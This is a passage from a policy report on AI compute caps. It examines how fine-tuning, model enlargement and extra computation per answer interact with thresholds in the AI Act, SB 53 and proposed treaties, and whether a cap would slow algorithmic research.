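Small amounts of further training mostly improve particular skills, such as mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos cite evidence that general performance rises noticeably, by about 2 per cent, once the extra training reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be 5.5e24 FLOP, which is more than the strictest proposed cap allows for training a new model from scratch.

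The AI Act and SB 53 count fine-tuning compute toward their thresholds, but President Biden's revoked executive order left the matter unclear. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a model already above its threshold as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with at least 3e25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It limits further training of older models to a tenth of its main cap, so a violation would need only a tenth of the hardware and be harder to find.

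A related technique enlarges a trained model and continues training it, which takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order covered cases where both the original and the enlarged model stay below the threshold.

#### More computing for each answer

Many models give better answers if they can work through a problem at length or try it several times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can make up for training with about a hundredth of the compute. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP might match one trained with 1e26, at least on suitable problems.

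A model the size of Covenant-72B needs about 1.5e14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as much computation for a single answer would take an H100 about six minutes at 40 per cent utilisation, and somewhat longer in practice because writing text uses a chip less efficiently than training does. At $2.75 an hour, six minutes costs about 28 cents. A company serving millions of people would find the extra cost hard to bear, but someone who wanted help with one dangerous task would not.

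The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 do not count compute used to answer questions. Counting it would be difficult because the amount varies with each request and, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, developers rarely publish the figures.

### Whether a cap would slow the research too

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so a cap might slow the progress that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the total compute and the hardware used for the experiments in each original paper, then calculates how many of the innovations would have been possible under various restrictions.

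About half of the algorithmic innovations would still have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4e19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A ban on single runs above 1e24 FLOP is far looser than either restriction, so by itself it would have prevented few of the experiments behind these innovations.

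The 2025 study leaves out failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and much of the later work needed to show that ideas work in large models. It also omits the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations was growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would need about 1e24 FLOP by 2028, and a strict cap might then slow research more than it would have in the past.

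Other evidence suggests that large experiments matter more than Barnett's count implies. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the most valuable advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer shows how both findings can be right, because its inventors needed little compute but its largest benefits appeared only in much bigger models. Under a cap, researchers could still have such ideas, but they couldn't lawfully test them in a very large run.

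Developers might also change what they work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past innovations may have favoured large runs because developers expected to keep making their runs larger. If a cap ruled that out for years, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and those methods would weaken the cap fastest.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more slowly algorithms would improve with less compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra research effort can replace compute for experiments. Effort replaces compute easily in its main model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the leading companies.

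In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on AI research, as well as a compute cap, to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is more feasible while few people can advance the field. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and the interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Published methods are also almost impossible to withdraw, so restrictions would affect only future discoveries.

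A cap that eventually fails can still give people time to prepare. If it halved the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, the compute needed for a given ability would take 4.2 years to fall from 1e25 to 1e24 FLOP, instead of 2.1. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how such a delay could be useful when responsible developers reach an ability first, because they and others can study it, improve safety practices and prepare defences before it spreads. Under a cap, nobody would have the most advanced models to study, so the time would have to go into work that doesn't need them, such as securing computer systems or improving ways to monitor chips.
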